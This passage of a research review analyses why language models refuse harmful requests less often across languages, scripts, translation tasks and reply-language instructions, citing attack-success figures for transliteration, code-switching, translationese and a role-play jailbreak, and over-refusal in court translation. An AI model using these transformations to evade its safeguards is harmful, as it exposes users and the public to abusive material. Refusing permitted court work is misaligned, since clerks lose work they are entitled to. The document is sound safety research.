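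A model that can't read a prompt would prefer each answer about half the time, and most of the zero-shot rates are not far from 50%. Qwen's rate rose about as much from high-resource to zero-shot languages on neutral topics (18 points) as on safety-critical ones (20 points), as one would expect if it understood less in general. Some models did agree with more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is too often to be explained by guessing. But in a published example, the agreeing answer repeats more of the user's words, and a model may favor repeated words without understanding them.

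### The same language in another script

Transliteration keeps a language's words and changes their letters, and with them the tokens, so it comes closer to a natural experiment. Ifebi and colleagues included it in *Minionese*, which tests three open models on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages at four resource levels. They compared four versions of each prompt:

- an ordinary translation;
- a transliteration, into Latin letters for most languages and into Cyrillic for Romance ones;
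- code-switching, which translates only the words that make the request harmful and leaves the rest in English;
- "translationese", made by translating a prompt into the language, back into English and out again.

| Harmful requests not refused | Translation | Translationese | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 51% | 98% |
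| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | – | 0% |

The first two rows might suggest that new tokens are enough to destroy refusal, but they may not support the fragmentation explanation, because Latin letters often mean fewer tokens. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey, lists lower fertility (fewer tokens per word) among the practical advantages of transliteration. If the romanized Hindi prompts took fewer tokens than the originals, refusal collapsed as splitting decreased, the opposite of what the fragmentation explanation predicts. Ifebi and colleagues don't report token counts, so this is a guess.

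Romanizing a prompt also makes it less like anything in the safety data, and it can remove information. The romanized Chinese prompts leave out tone marks, so many different words look the same, and Llama failed to refuse 97% of them. Ifebi and colleagues counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. They filtered out very short answers and answers in the wrong language, but a fluent reply would still count even if the model had misunderstood the prompt.

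Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little more than the accents, yet Qwen refused a tenth of the prompts before romanization and all of them after. Different tokens are unlikely to explain such a large change. A problem with the conversion or the scoring seems more likely, so the 99% may be unreliable too.

Translationese keeps the script and most of the words, so it should hardly change the number of tokens per word. But it more than tripled the share of prompts that the models failed to refuse in Hindi and Korean. The extra rounds of translation may have made the harmful meaning less clear.

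Llama failed to refuse 82% of the code-switched prompts with Yoruba words and 85% of those with Zulu words, even though most of the text was in English. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the dangerous words themselves, which must be true if fragmentation is the cause. But a model that had never learned those words would also fail, however the tokenizer split them.

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that romanizing prompts had the opposite effect, cutting compliance from 75.5% to 41.6% across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages. But these prompts combined harmless tasks with adversarial instructions, and the models had to state their decision in a fixed format, so the drop doesn't show that the models recognized harm better. The correlations with romanization and tokenization were also weak, at about 0.3.

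Script may affect a model's output even when the model understands the text. *Script Gap* (2025) tested models on sorting health messages in Indian languages and found that they did 8.6% worse on average when the messages were in Latin letters. The models' written reasoning still identified the patients' symptoms, so they seem to have understood the messages but used the information less reliably.

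### Cases that splitting doesn't explain

On ordinary translations, Llama failed to refuse 97% of the harmful requests in Zulu but only 15% in Hindi. Yet tokenizers split the two languages to a similar degree. Zulu takes 2 to 3 tokens per word, and Hindi takes about 2 with the original tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). Neither figure comes specifically from Llama's tokenizer, so the comparison is rough, but splitting probably isn't the main reason for such a large gap in refusals.

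The four West African languages tested in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) also normally use Latin letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English and 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Faruna points to tokenization and bias in the model's representations as explanations, but didn't count any tokens. The study used only 14 prompts per language, and the African prompts had cultural framings that the English ones lacked.

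*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models and found high refusal rates in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu. These rates should have been low if heavy splitting weakened refusal, but some of the refusals were indiscriminate, since one Mistral model refused 62% of harmless Punjabi prompts. The paper also ruled out unknown tokens as a cause, but it tested this with two tokenizers that none of the tested models use.

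The training studies provide stronger evidence. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety training nearly eliminated Apertus's harmful answers in Amharic, and such fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. Shah and colleagues say that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits how safe a model can be in a language. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Amharic result if Apertus splits Amharic as heavily as most models do. Splitting may still make it harder for refusal to carry over from English, but training data in the language seems able to make up for it.

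### The experiment that is missing

A clean test would be to train two models that differ only in their tokenizer, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. Meister and colleagues have trained models that differ only in their tokenizer, but they measured text prediction rather than refusal. Their models also have only 1.27 billion parameters, which may be too few to give usable answers in Gujarati.

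The cutting rule in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* would be convenient to vary, because changing it would alter how the tokenizer splits Gujarati with little effect on English, and the tokenizer's training text could stay the same. Both models should train on the same amount of text. If the number of tokens were fixed instead, the model with the more efficient tokenizer would train on more Gujarati, and it would again be unclear whether a difference in refusal came from the splitting or from the amount of data.

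Adding vocabulary to an existing model would take less compute than training a new one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* did this and cut the average number of tokens per word across eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. A model has to learn its new tokens through further training, so a fair comparison would train a copy with the old tokenizer on the same extra text.

Either experiment should include a comprehension probe and a harm score. If the model with more splitting understood the requests equally well but refused fewer of the harmful ones, splitting would have its own effect on refusal. If comprehension and refusal fell together, splitting would more likely be one reason models understand some languages poorly.

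## Does asking for a translation weaken refusal?

A translated harmful request is different from a request to translate harmful text. When a user asks in Swahili for an obscene roast, the request itself is harmful. If the user instead pastes in an obscene roast in English and asks for a Swahili version, the instruction is ordinary but the material is harmful. The model can't follow that instruction without writing out the abuse.

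This makes translation a plausible case of competing objectives. Developers want models to translate faithfully and completely, including the unpleasant parts, so the pull towards answering ($c$ in the toy formula) may be stronger than when a user asks the model to write an original roast.

### The same harmful text in nine tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues combined the same harmful texts with nine instructions. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, in ten categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. They then gave every text with each instruction to nine models, ranging from older ones such as Llama 2 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The same classifier labeled the results.

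| Task | Harmful outputs, average of nine models | Harmful outputs, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Summarize | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Explain with examples | 35.2% | 77.2% |
| Write a story based on the text | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Polish | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Extend | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Suggest ways to spread the content | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the same style | 9.5% | 2.1% |
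| Write posts about that group on the same topic | 7.1% | 0.4% |

Translation has the highest rate, but these figures don't measure refusal. The classifier had already flagged every input text, so it will probably flag a complete translation too, whereas a summary or a story can be milder without the model refusing anything. Polishing is a fairer comparison because it also reproduces the whole text. Its rate is 19 points lower than translation's, although a model can soften a text while polishing it.

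A bigger problem is that all the translations were into Chinese, while none of the other tasks asked for a change of language. Models may refuse less when they write in Chinese, whatever the task, and the classifier may flag Chinese text more or less readily than English. A request for a summary in Chinese would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of translating. The nine tasks also don't include asking the original harmful question directly, so the table can't show how much refusal drops when a user asks for a translation instead.

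A smaller experiment in the same study avoids the language problem. Six models used 94 hateful texts to write posts about a fictional character, and people labeled which posts were harmful. The instruction either allowed the model to add its own knowledge or restricted it to the supplied text. The restriction raised the share of harmful posts by 32 percentage points in GPT-4 Turbo, 23 in Vicuna, 13 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 in Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced none either way. So part of the risk in translation probably comes from confining the model to the user's material, which many other tasks also do. This looks like competing objectives, since only the instruction changed, but a model that adds its own knowledge may also just dilute the hateful text.

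### A stronger pull or a gap in training?

Chu and colleagues also read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a public set of human preference data from Anthropic, and found none that resembled a translation task. They suggest that this lack of exposure makes it harder for models to extend refusal to harmful material inside ordinary tasks. That supports a rival explanation, that translation is a case of mismatched generalization. In this account, the model learned to translate, but its safety training covered only refusing harmful questions and not translating harmful text, so the gap is in the tasks covered rather than the languages.

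Finding no cases in 500 samples means the true share is probably below 0.6%, which could still be several hundred cases in a set of 100,000 examples. That could be enough to affect a model, since Deng and colleagues more than halved ChatGPT's unsafe answers outside English with only 15 harmful examples per language. The safety data for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is private and may well include translations. How often the other eight tasks appear in hh-rlhf also matters. If it contains no examples of polishing harmful text either, missing data can't easily explain why models produce more harmful translations than harmful polished texts.

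Translation examples seem to have been scarce in at least one other training set. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), a study of multilingual safety training, found that the original model translated better than the further-trained versions, and attributes this to a lack of translation examples in the training data. This result concerns translation quality, though, not whether the models refused to translate harmful text.

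In another experiment, Chu and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize the harm. They asked six models to translate the 94 hateful texts, either with a plain instruction or with an instruction to check first whether the text broke the rules. With the check, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models' rates were below 5%. The models acted on their own verdicts more than 93% of the time, refusing to translate texts they had judged harmful and translating the others.

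The models seem to have translated without assessing the material, which means a low $h$ in the toy formula. If the instruction to translate had overpowered refusal, a model that had just judged a text to be hateful should often have translated it anyway, because the instruction was still there. This evidence isn't decisive, because asking for a check also implies that refusing is acceptable, which may weaken the pull towards answering.

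Four of the six models were 29 to 49 percentage points more likely to translate harmful text when it made up a tenth of a document than when it made up the whole document. The instruction was the same in both cases, so a stronger incentive to follow it can't explain the difference. A weaker signal of harm can explain it, although this may matter only because the models were also being told to translate.

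In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Meta researchers tried to translate toxic posts from 17 languages into English so they could classify them, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused to translate some. This suggests that refusal carries over to translation to some extent, even if safety training included few translations. Fine-tuning the model on translation data lowered its measured refusal rate in every language. The size of the drop is uncertain because an automatic detector counted the refusals, and only 40% of the outputs it flagged were real refusals in a check of Levantine Arabic.

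Competing objectives predicts a drop in refusals, since the extra training rewarded the model for translating. The drop would also fit mismatched generalization if the model had learned to treat translation as a separate task that its refusal training didn't cover. Or fine-tuning may have weakened refusal in general. The researchers measured refusals only on translations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the fine-tuned model on direct harmful requests would at least show whether the change was limited to translation.

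### Criminal rulings in four languages

Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models for draft translations and short summaries, but the models sometimes refuse because the rulings describe violent and sexual crimes. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues tested for this problem in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (June 2026). They selected 100 severe passages from public rulings and used Grok 4.3 to translate them, so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English. They asked five open models to translate or summarize the passages, running each prompt three times. Three other models judged whether each answer was a refusal or contained a disclaimer, such as a warning about disturbing content.

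The table shows the results for translation, by the language in which the model had to write:

| | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Disclaimers, Llama 3.3 70B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Disclaimers, Apertus 70B | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Disclaimers, Gemma 4 31B | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

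Qwen 3, the fifth model, never refused or added a disclaimer. Llama refused about seven times as often when translating into French as when translating into German, although the passages described the same crimes. The source language can't explain this difference, because Llama's refusal rate varied only between 4.6% and 8.8% across source languages.

Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute these differences to uneven safety training across languages. That may be right, but the cause can't simply be that some languages were left out of the training, since Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety in all four. The language where the peak falls also varies by model, as did the least safe language in Zhang and colleagues' study.

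The test also compares tasks more fairly than Chu and colleagues' study, because most of the summaries, like the translations, were in a different language from the passage. GPT-OSS refused 7.0% of translations and 14.7% of summaries, so translation seems to weaken its refusals. Llama's rates were much closer, at 6.4% and 7.2%. Gemma almost never refused, but it added disclaimers to 26.5% of translations and only 8.2% of summaries. Apertus added them to 8.1% of translations and 10.5% of summaries, which contradicts the paper's own claim that all three models that add disclaimers do so more often for translations.

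#### Changing only the language of the instruction

Someone who wants a German passage translated into French can ask in German or in French. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that asking in the language of the passage, rather than the target language, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 in Llama and 2.6 in GPT-OSS. The odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers, so a refusal rate of 5% would rise to about 8% in Llama and 12% in GPT-OSS.

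This is strong evidence that language itself affects refusal. The passage and the language of the answer are the same in both versions, so the difference can't come from a bad translation of the passage, how the tokenizer splits it or the severity of the crime. It also can't come from an unusually forceful French instruction, because each language is the source and the target equally often. Most comparisons of harmful requests in different languages can't rule out so many other causes.

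The comparison is much weaker evidence about how strongly instructions influence the model, because both versions ask for the same thing. An instruction in French might push the model harder towards producing French text, which would be a form of competing objectives. But a prompt entirely in German might also look more like the examples in the safety data than one that mixes German and French, in which case the explanation would be mismatched generalization.

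An instruction in a third language would help to separate these possibilities. A request in Italian for a French translation of a German passage mixes languages, but it lacks the extra push towards French that an instruction written in French might give. If the model refused this request as rarely as it does when the instruction is in French, mixing languages would be the more likely cause. If it refused as often as it does when the instruction is in German, the more likely cause would be the push towards French. The study left out such prompts because people rarely write them.

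Wuhrmann and colleagues also varied Llama's system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They used 500 prompts, half of which had previously led to a refusal or a disclaimer. A single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate. A longer system prompt, which instructed the model to reproduce disturbing material in full without refusing or adding warnings, mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals.

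The explicit order did not work better than the single sentence, although it should have if refusal simply gave way to stronger instructions. Mentioning the court may have made the passages seem less harmful, while the order's references to explicit and violent material may have had the opposite effect. The researchers ran each prompt only once with each system prompt and say a larger test is needed, so the comparison is tentative.

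### Refusals in one direction only

Refusals also occur in ordinary machine translation, though rarely. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) compared translation systems on 997 general sentences in English, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovene, in all 20 directions. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty answers (0.55%), and PaLM-2, an older Google model, returned 23 (0.12%). The sentences that got empty answers all touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing or sex.

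One English sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. Kot and colleagues conclude that the direction of translation matters as well as the content. One example can't establish that, because refusals are partly random. In the Swiss study, about two thirds of the model-prompt combinations that ever produced a refusal or disclaimer did so in only one or two of the three runs. An empty answer may also come from a separate filter that checks the text before or after the model processes it, in which case it isn't evidence about the model's safety training.

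### When translating is the right answer

Chu and colleagues treat a harmful translation as a failure. They cite a professional code of ethics that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public, and a U.S. criminal case involving translations of extremist texts. A translation can add harm by making a text available to people who couldn't read the original.

Some developers nevertheless allow translations of harmful text on purpose. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), treated disallowed content in another language as equivalent to the original. But it made an exception for some transformations of restricted material that the user supplies. The exception did not cover sexual content involving minors. The version of GPT-5.2 that Chu and colleagues tested dates from December 2025, so OpenAI may have intended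 to allow some of its harmful translations. If so, failed safety training is not needed to explain them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version of these rules in October 2026.

Translating abusive posts can help content moderators detect them. *Translate, then Detect* compared classification systems in 16 languages. In 13 of them, the best system that first translated posts into English beat the best available classifier that worked on the original text and hadn't been trained on similar data. If the translating model refuses, the English classifier has no translation to classify.

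Safety researchers need translations of harmful prompts to build their tests, and refusals to translate them can corrupt the data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, describes a Swahili refusal found during the classifier's development that had passed an English keyword filter and kept a harmless label. If a refusal like this replaced a harmful prompt in a test set, models would look safer in Swahili than they are, because the text would no longer ask for anything harmful. A model also checked whether translations kept the original intent, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts whose translations a manual review found accurate.

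Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend removing the refusal direction from models that courts use for translation, a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced. This cut Llama's refusals on the court passages from 6.8% to zero with almost no loss of translation quality, but it also raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests from 14.5% to 55.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider this acceptable for a model that runs on the court's own computers with restricted access. A public chatbot has no such restriction, and it usually can't distinguish a moderator who asks for a translation from someone who plans to post it.

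## Does an instruction to reply in a given language weaken refusal?

A user can set the reply language without asking for a translation, by adding "reply in Hindi" to an English request, and a developer can put the same line in the system prompt. The instruction contains nothing harmful and leaves the request unchanged, so if it weakens refusal, the reason can't be that the request was badly translated or misunderstood.

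### Two reasons it might

The first possible reason is competing objectives. An instruction to reply in Hindi is harmless and easy to check, and developers train models to follow such instructions. If the model usually refuses with a stock sentence in English, that refusal breaks the instruction, while helping in Hindi doesn't. Wei and colleagues' rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked in a similar way.

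But a model can satisfy both aims by refusing in Hindi. The aims conflict only if the model tends to refuse in English whatever the language of the conversation. Some models do seem to do this, such as the smaller Llama that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained only on English refusals.

The rival explanation, mismatched generalization, is that the instruction moves the answer into a language in which the model has had less refusal training. Training on English refusals directly raises the probability of certain English openings, such as an apology, but affects a Hindi apology only indirectly. On this view, how strict the instruction is hardly matters, and refusal should weaken most in the languages with the least safety data.

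### Do models keep to the language?

An instruction to reply in a given language can compete with refusal only if the model has some tendency to follow it. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested models in 15 languages and found that even the strongest models didn't always answer in the language the user wanted. Training has since fixed much of this. On the same benchmark, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 often switched to English, while Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3 with multilingual instruction tuning almost never did.

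Newer models still make mistakes when the reply language differs from the rest of the prompt. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short harmless tasks, such as finding the final time of a rescheduled meeting. They used every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the reply. Answers were in the right language 97.5% of the time when all three matched, and 86.0% when only the reply language differed. A single English word like "Room" in a Chinese answer counted as a failure, so the models probably ignored the instruction outright in far fewer than 14% of those cases.

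The reply language also affected whether the answers were correct. Models got the meaning right 94.2% of the time when replying in English and 85.1% when replying in Chinese, while the languages of the instruction and the source text made almost no difference. A model that generally makes more mistakes in Chinese may also make more mistakes about what to refuse, even if its safety training has no special weakness.

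The instruction may also affect only the visible answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning tend to do so in English, even when told to use another language. If that reasoning determines whether a model refuses, the language of the final answer may matter less.

An older experiment with ChatGPT fits this idea. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ChatGPT answered unsafe non-English requests more safely when told to think in English and then reply in the original language. Its refusals also became more like its English ones. So an instruction that sets the reply language doesn't always weaken refusal. But ChatGPT would normally have replied in the user's language anyway, so the improvement probably came from the instruction to think in English.

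### One request, two reply languages

Nawal and colleagues varied the reply language by itself in their page-fetching study. The request stayed in English, and the harmful page was a translation into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The system prompt told the model to write its entire response either in English or in the page's language, with no other change in wording.

The researchers also ran the translated pages with no instruction about the reply, which gives a rough baseline. These are the results for the four closed models, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

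| Instruction about the reply | Answers in English | Scored answers | Harmful share | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 96% | 1,783 | 42.7% | about 760 |
| English only | 99.2% | 1,914 | 43.5% | about 830 |
| Page's language only | 2.6% | 1,602 | 57.4% | about 920 |

Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers. Their average rate was 3.1 points lower than with English pages in the closed models and 0.9 points lower in the small ones. Both groups still answered mostly in English, so reading harmful material in another language doesn't seem to weaken refusal much. The closed models did give a new reason for not complying, citing trouble with the language in 9% of their answers about translated pages.

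Adding the English-only instruction changed the harmful share by less than a percentage point. A strict language instruction therefore seems to have little effect when the model would have used that language anyway. The share rose by 14 points when the model had to use the page's language instead.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model received the instruction before it decided whether to fetch the page. The closed models produced 16% fewer scored answers when told to reply in the page's language than when told to reply in English, so the number of harmful answers rose by only about a tenth. Some of the missing answers may have been empty or failed. But if the models did fetch less often, that counts against the idea that the instruction simply made them less cautious.

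Nawal and colleagues limited their main comparison to requests for which the same model fetched the page and gave a scorable answer under both instructions. On these requests, harm in the closed models rose from 50.3% to 57.4%.

| Models | Page language | Harmful, English required | Harmful, page's language required | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Chinese, Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
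| Closed | Igbo, Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Mid-sized | Chinese, Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% | +12.5 (7.1 to 17.9) |
| Mid-sized | Igbo, Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% | −0.8 (−4.7 to 3.1) |
| Small | Chinese, Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% | −1.8 (−5.2 to 1.6) |
| Small | Igbo, Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% | −13.3 (−18.0 to −8.4) |

This makes the two conditions much more alike but doesn't remove the selection. Requests that got past the fetching decision twice may be the ones these models treat most leniently.

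The increase doesn't seem to come from the judge scoring foreign text more harshly. When the researchers translated the closed models' answers into English and scored them again, harm still rose, from 50.3% to 56.3%. With GPT-5.5 as a second judge, it rose from 48.7% to 54.1%.

Both conditions contain an equally strict instruction, so the presence of an instruction can't explain the difference between them, but the language it specifies could. This rules out the simplest version of competing objectives, in which any firm instruction makes the model less likely to refuse. A narrower version remains possible, because a stock English refusal complies with "English only" but violates "Hindi only".

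The closed models don't fit the narrower version well either. When they had to use the page's language, 35% of the paired answers were refusals, although fewer than 3% of their answers overall were in English. More than nine in ten of those refusals must therefore have been in another language. The models could evidently refuse without switching to English, though the refusals they failed to give might still have depended on it.

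#### Lost refusals and lost excuses

Among the closed models' paired answers, 183 became harmful when the reply language changed and 80 became harmless, a net increase of 103 harmful answers. Of the 183, 95 had been refusals under the English instruction, while 59 of the 80 went from harmful answers to refusals. Lost refusals therefore account for a net 36 of that increase, or about a third.

Another 36 are lost deflections, in which a model declined because of the page's language when told to answer in English, but helped when told to answer in that language. These refusals made the English condition look somewhat safer than it was.

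The share of refusals fell by 7.8 points in Chinese and 9.9 in Hindi, more than half the size of the 12.3-point rise in harm. Refusals rose by 7.3 points in Igbo and 17.6 in Swahili.

### Why Chinese and Hindi?

Neither explanation fits this pattern. If refusals fell because the model lacked safety data in the reply language, they should have fallen most in Igbo and Swahili. If they fell because the instruction conflicted with a stock English refusal, they should have fallen in all four languages, since the instruction was equally strict in each.

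Part of the pattern comes from individual models. GPT-4.1's harmful answers fell by 21.7 points in Swahili. Without GPT-4.1, the closed models' increase in Igbo and Swahili is 9.2 points, not far from the 12.3 points in the two better-resourced languages, Chinese and Hindi. Among the mid-sized models, Qwen 3.5's harmful answers rose by 35.6 points in Chinese, and it accounts for 70% of that group's increase in Chinese and Hindi.

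The rival explanation doesn't easily explain the Qwen result. Chinese is probably one of the languages that Alibaba covered best in safety training, yet it's the only one of the four languages in which the model's harm rate changed much. The Chinese training may have covered different topics from the English training, but the experiment didn't test that.

In the small models, poor writing ability probably explains the drop in harm in Igbo and Swahili. When the models had to answer in Igbo, only 9% of their audited non-harmful answers were refusals, and 70% were failures such as broken text. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 caused the whole decrease. Without it, harm in the two languages rose by a statistically insignificant 1.7 points.

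The closed models wrote better, and refusals made up 81% of their audited non-harmful answers in Igbo and 91% in Swahili. Limited ability could still have contributed. A refusal takes only a sentence or two, while harmful instructions may take hundreds of words, so a model that struggles to write Swahili might be more likely to refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by checking whether the same models also refuse more harmless requests when they must reply in Swahili.

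Translating a request usually changes the language of the answer as well. The closed models answered Chinese and Hindi requests in English only about 6% of the time. Among requests with scored answers in both languages, translation raised harm by 22 points in Chinese, 19 in Hindi, 39 in Igbo and 29 in Swahili. The 12-point effect of the reply language could account for more than half of the increase in Chinese and Hindi, but very little in Igbo and Swahili. The comparison is rough because the translated requests came with English pages, while the reply-language test used translated pages.

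Measurements inside models give the rival explanation some support. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for safety features, which predict whether an answer will be harmful, and language features, which predict the language of the prompt. The two kinds pointed in similar directions in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but stayed mostly separate in Gemma 2 9B. Altering the safety features could also change the language of the answer, in one case completely.

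If refusal and language share some internal mechanisms, specifying the reply language might disturb refusal. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested the reverse, and they didn't vary the reply language separately from the prompt's. Nawal and colleagues' results offer a loose match, because a newer Gemma model barely changed with the reply language while a newer Qwen changed a lot. However, the Gemma model already gave harmful answers nearly 80% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

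### When the instruction asks for English

An instruction to reply in English can also increase harmful answers. *IndicSafeEval* tested 180 Punjabi prompts, each a persuasively worded request for help with something illegal. When an instruction to respond in English regardless of the user's language was added, harmful answers rose from 124 (68.9%) to 148 (82.2%).

The baseline had no instruction, so this test can't separate the effect of English from the effect of being given an instruction. In Nawal and colleagues' tests of small models, the harm rate was 13.3 points higher when the models were told to answer in English than when they were told to answer in Igbo or Swahili. English itself is therefore a plausible cause of the Punjabi result. Both results are easy to explain if the models wrote more usable answers in English, and *IndicSafeEval* gives an example of a model that answered a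 Punjabi prompt in Telugu.

*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) found that requiring output in a language other than English consistently lowered the success of a jailbreak based on the prompt's format. The effect of a reply-language instruction therefore varies. It can weaken refusal, as in Chinese and Hindi, or mainly change how well the model can write the harmful answer.

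### The control that is missing

Nawal and colleagues' runs come close to two of the three conditions a proper test needs, one with no instruction and one with an instruction to reply in a given language. They lack the third, an equally strict instruction unrelated to language. Without it, the runs can't show whether "Hindi only" weakens refusal because of Hindi or because it requires the model to depart from its usual way of answering, which "English only" doesn't.

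An instruction to write only in lower-case letters would be a good control for the reply-language instruction. It is harmless and easy to check, and although it rules out a stock refusal that starts with a capital letter, the model can still refuse in lower case. A forced choice between fixed answers would be a poor control, because it may leave no permitted way to refuse. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that such formats can make models comply when they would otherwise refuse, even though the formats have nothing to do with language.

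All three conditions should use the same English requests, and the model should answer normally without fetching anything, so that every request reaches the answering stage. Researchers would also need to use harmless prompts to check that the model follows both instructions about equally often. If the lower-case instruction weakened refusal as much as the Hindi instruction did, that would favor competing objectives. If only the Hindi instruction weakened it, the language of the answer would be the better explanation.

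Harmless requests that look risky would provide a second check. In the toy formula, a drop in refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 88% could come from a stronger pull of instructions ($c = 1$) or a weaker effect of recognised harm ($g = 0.8$). Refusals of the risky-looking requests ($h = 1$) would fall from 27% to 12% in the first case but only to 23% in the second. Detecting the drop from 95% to 88% by the usual statistical standards would take about 250 harmful prompts per condition, and Nawal and colleagues already have more than that.

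## Do language and instruction pressure act together?

The reply-language tests keep the harmful request in English. Changing both the language of the request and the pressure to comply would compare mismatched generalization with competing objectives more directly. For example, each request could be written in English and in Swahili, with and without an added instruction urging the model to answer, which gives four versions.

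### What separate causes would look like

The sum inside the brackets of the toy formula is the log-odds of refusal, the logarithm of refusals divided by non-refusals. If Swahili only weakens the effect of recognised harm ($g$) and the instruction only adds to the pull towards answering ($c$), each lowers that sum by a fixed amount, regardless of the other. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a non-refusal in Swahili divided by the odds in English, is then the same with or without the instruction. If the effect of one factor depends on the other, the ratio changes.

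The table uses the earlier numbers ($h = 5$, $b = 2$, and $g$ falling from 1 to 0.4):

| Case | Refusals, English | Refusals, Swahili | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 95% | 50% | 20 |
| Same pull in both languages ($c = 2$) | 73% | 12% | 20 |
| Instruction halves the effect of recognised harm | 62% | 27% | 4.5 |
| Instruction poorly understood in Swahili ($c = 2$ and $0.5$) | 73% | 38% | 4.5 |
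| Model trained to resist the instruction in English only ($c = 0.5$ and $2$) | 92% | 12% | 90 |

Percentage points would mislead here, because the gap between languages in the second row grows from 45 to 61 points even though the two causes don't interact. A changed ratio shows that the causes aren't separate, but not how they are linked, since the third and fourth rows both give a ratio of 4.5.

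Averaging over requests can also make the gap between languages shrink under an instruction when there is no interaction. Suppose the log-odds of refusal in English are 6 for half of the requests and 2 for the rest, another language lowers each by 1, and an instruction lowers each by 4. The odds ratio between the languages, calculated from the average refusal rates, falls from 2.5 without the instruction to 1.6 with it. Mixing easy and hard requests in this way can shrink a ratio towards 1 but can't push it past 1, so a reversal is much better evidence of an interaction than a shrinking gap.

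### MultiJail with and without pressure

Deng and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2023. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the MultiJail prompts, first alone and then with a popular English role-play instruction that also told the model not to refuse. The table shows the rates of unsafe answers and the odds ratios against English calculated from them.

| Language | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, pressured | Odds ratio | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, pressured | Odds ratio |
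|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 72.1% | – | 1.0% | 28.3% | – |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 81.3% | 3.6 → 1.7 | 3.5% | 41.9% | 3.8 → 1.8 |
| Italian | 2.9% | 83.2% | 4.6 → 1.9 | 2.5% | 44.4% | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 81.3% | 13.5 → 1.7 | 4.8% | 34.3% | 5.2 → 1.3 |
| Arabic | 6.0% | 82.5% | 10.0 → 1.8 | 3.5% | 29.8% | 3.8 → 1.1 |
| Korean | 9.8% | 80.0% | 17.1 → 1.6 | 3.8% | 34.9% | 4.1 → 1.4 |
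| Thai | 18.1% | 81.9% | 34.6 → 1.8 | 5.1% | 46.7% | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 83.2% | 61.6 → 1.9 | 12.7% | 38.4% | 15.1 → 1.6 |
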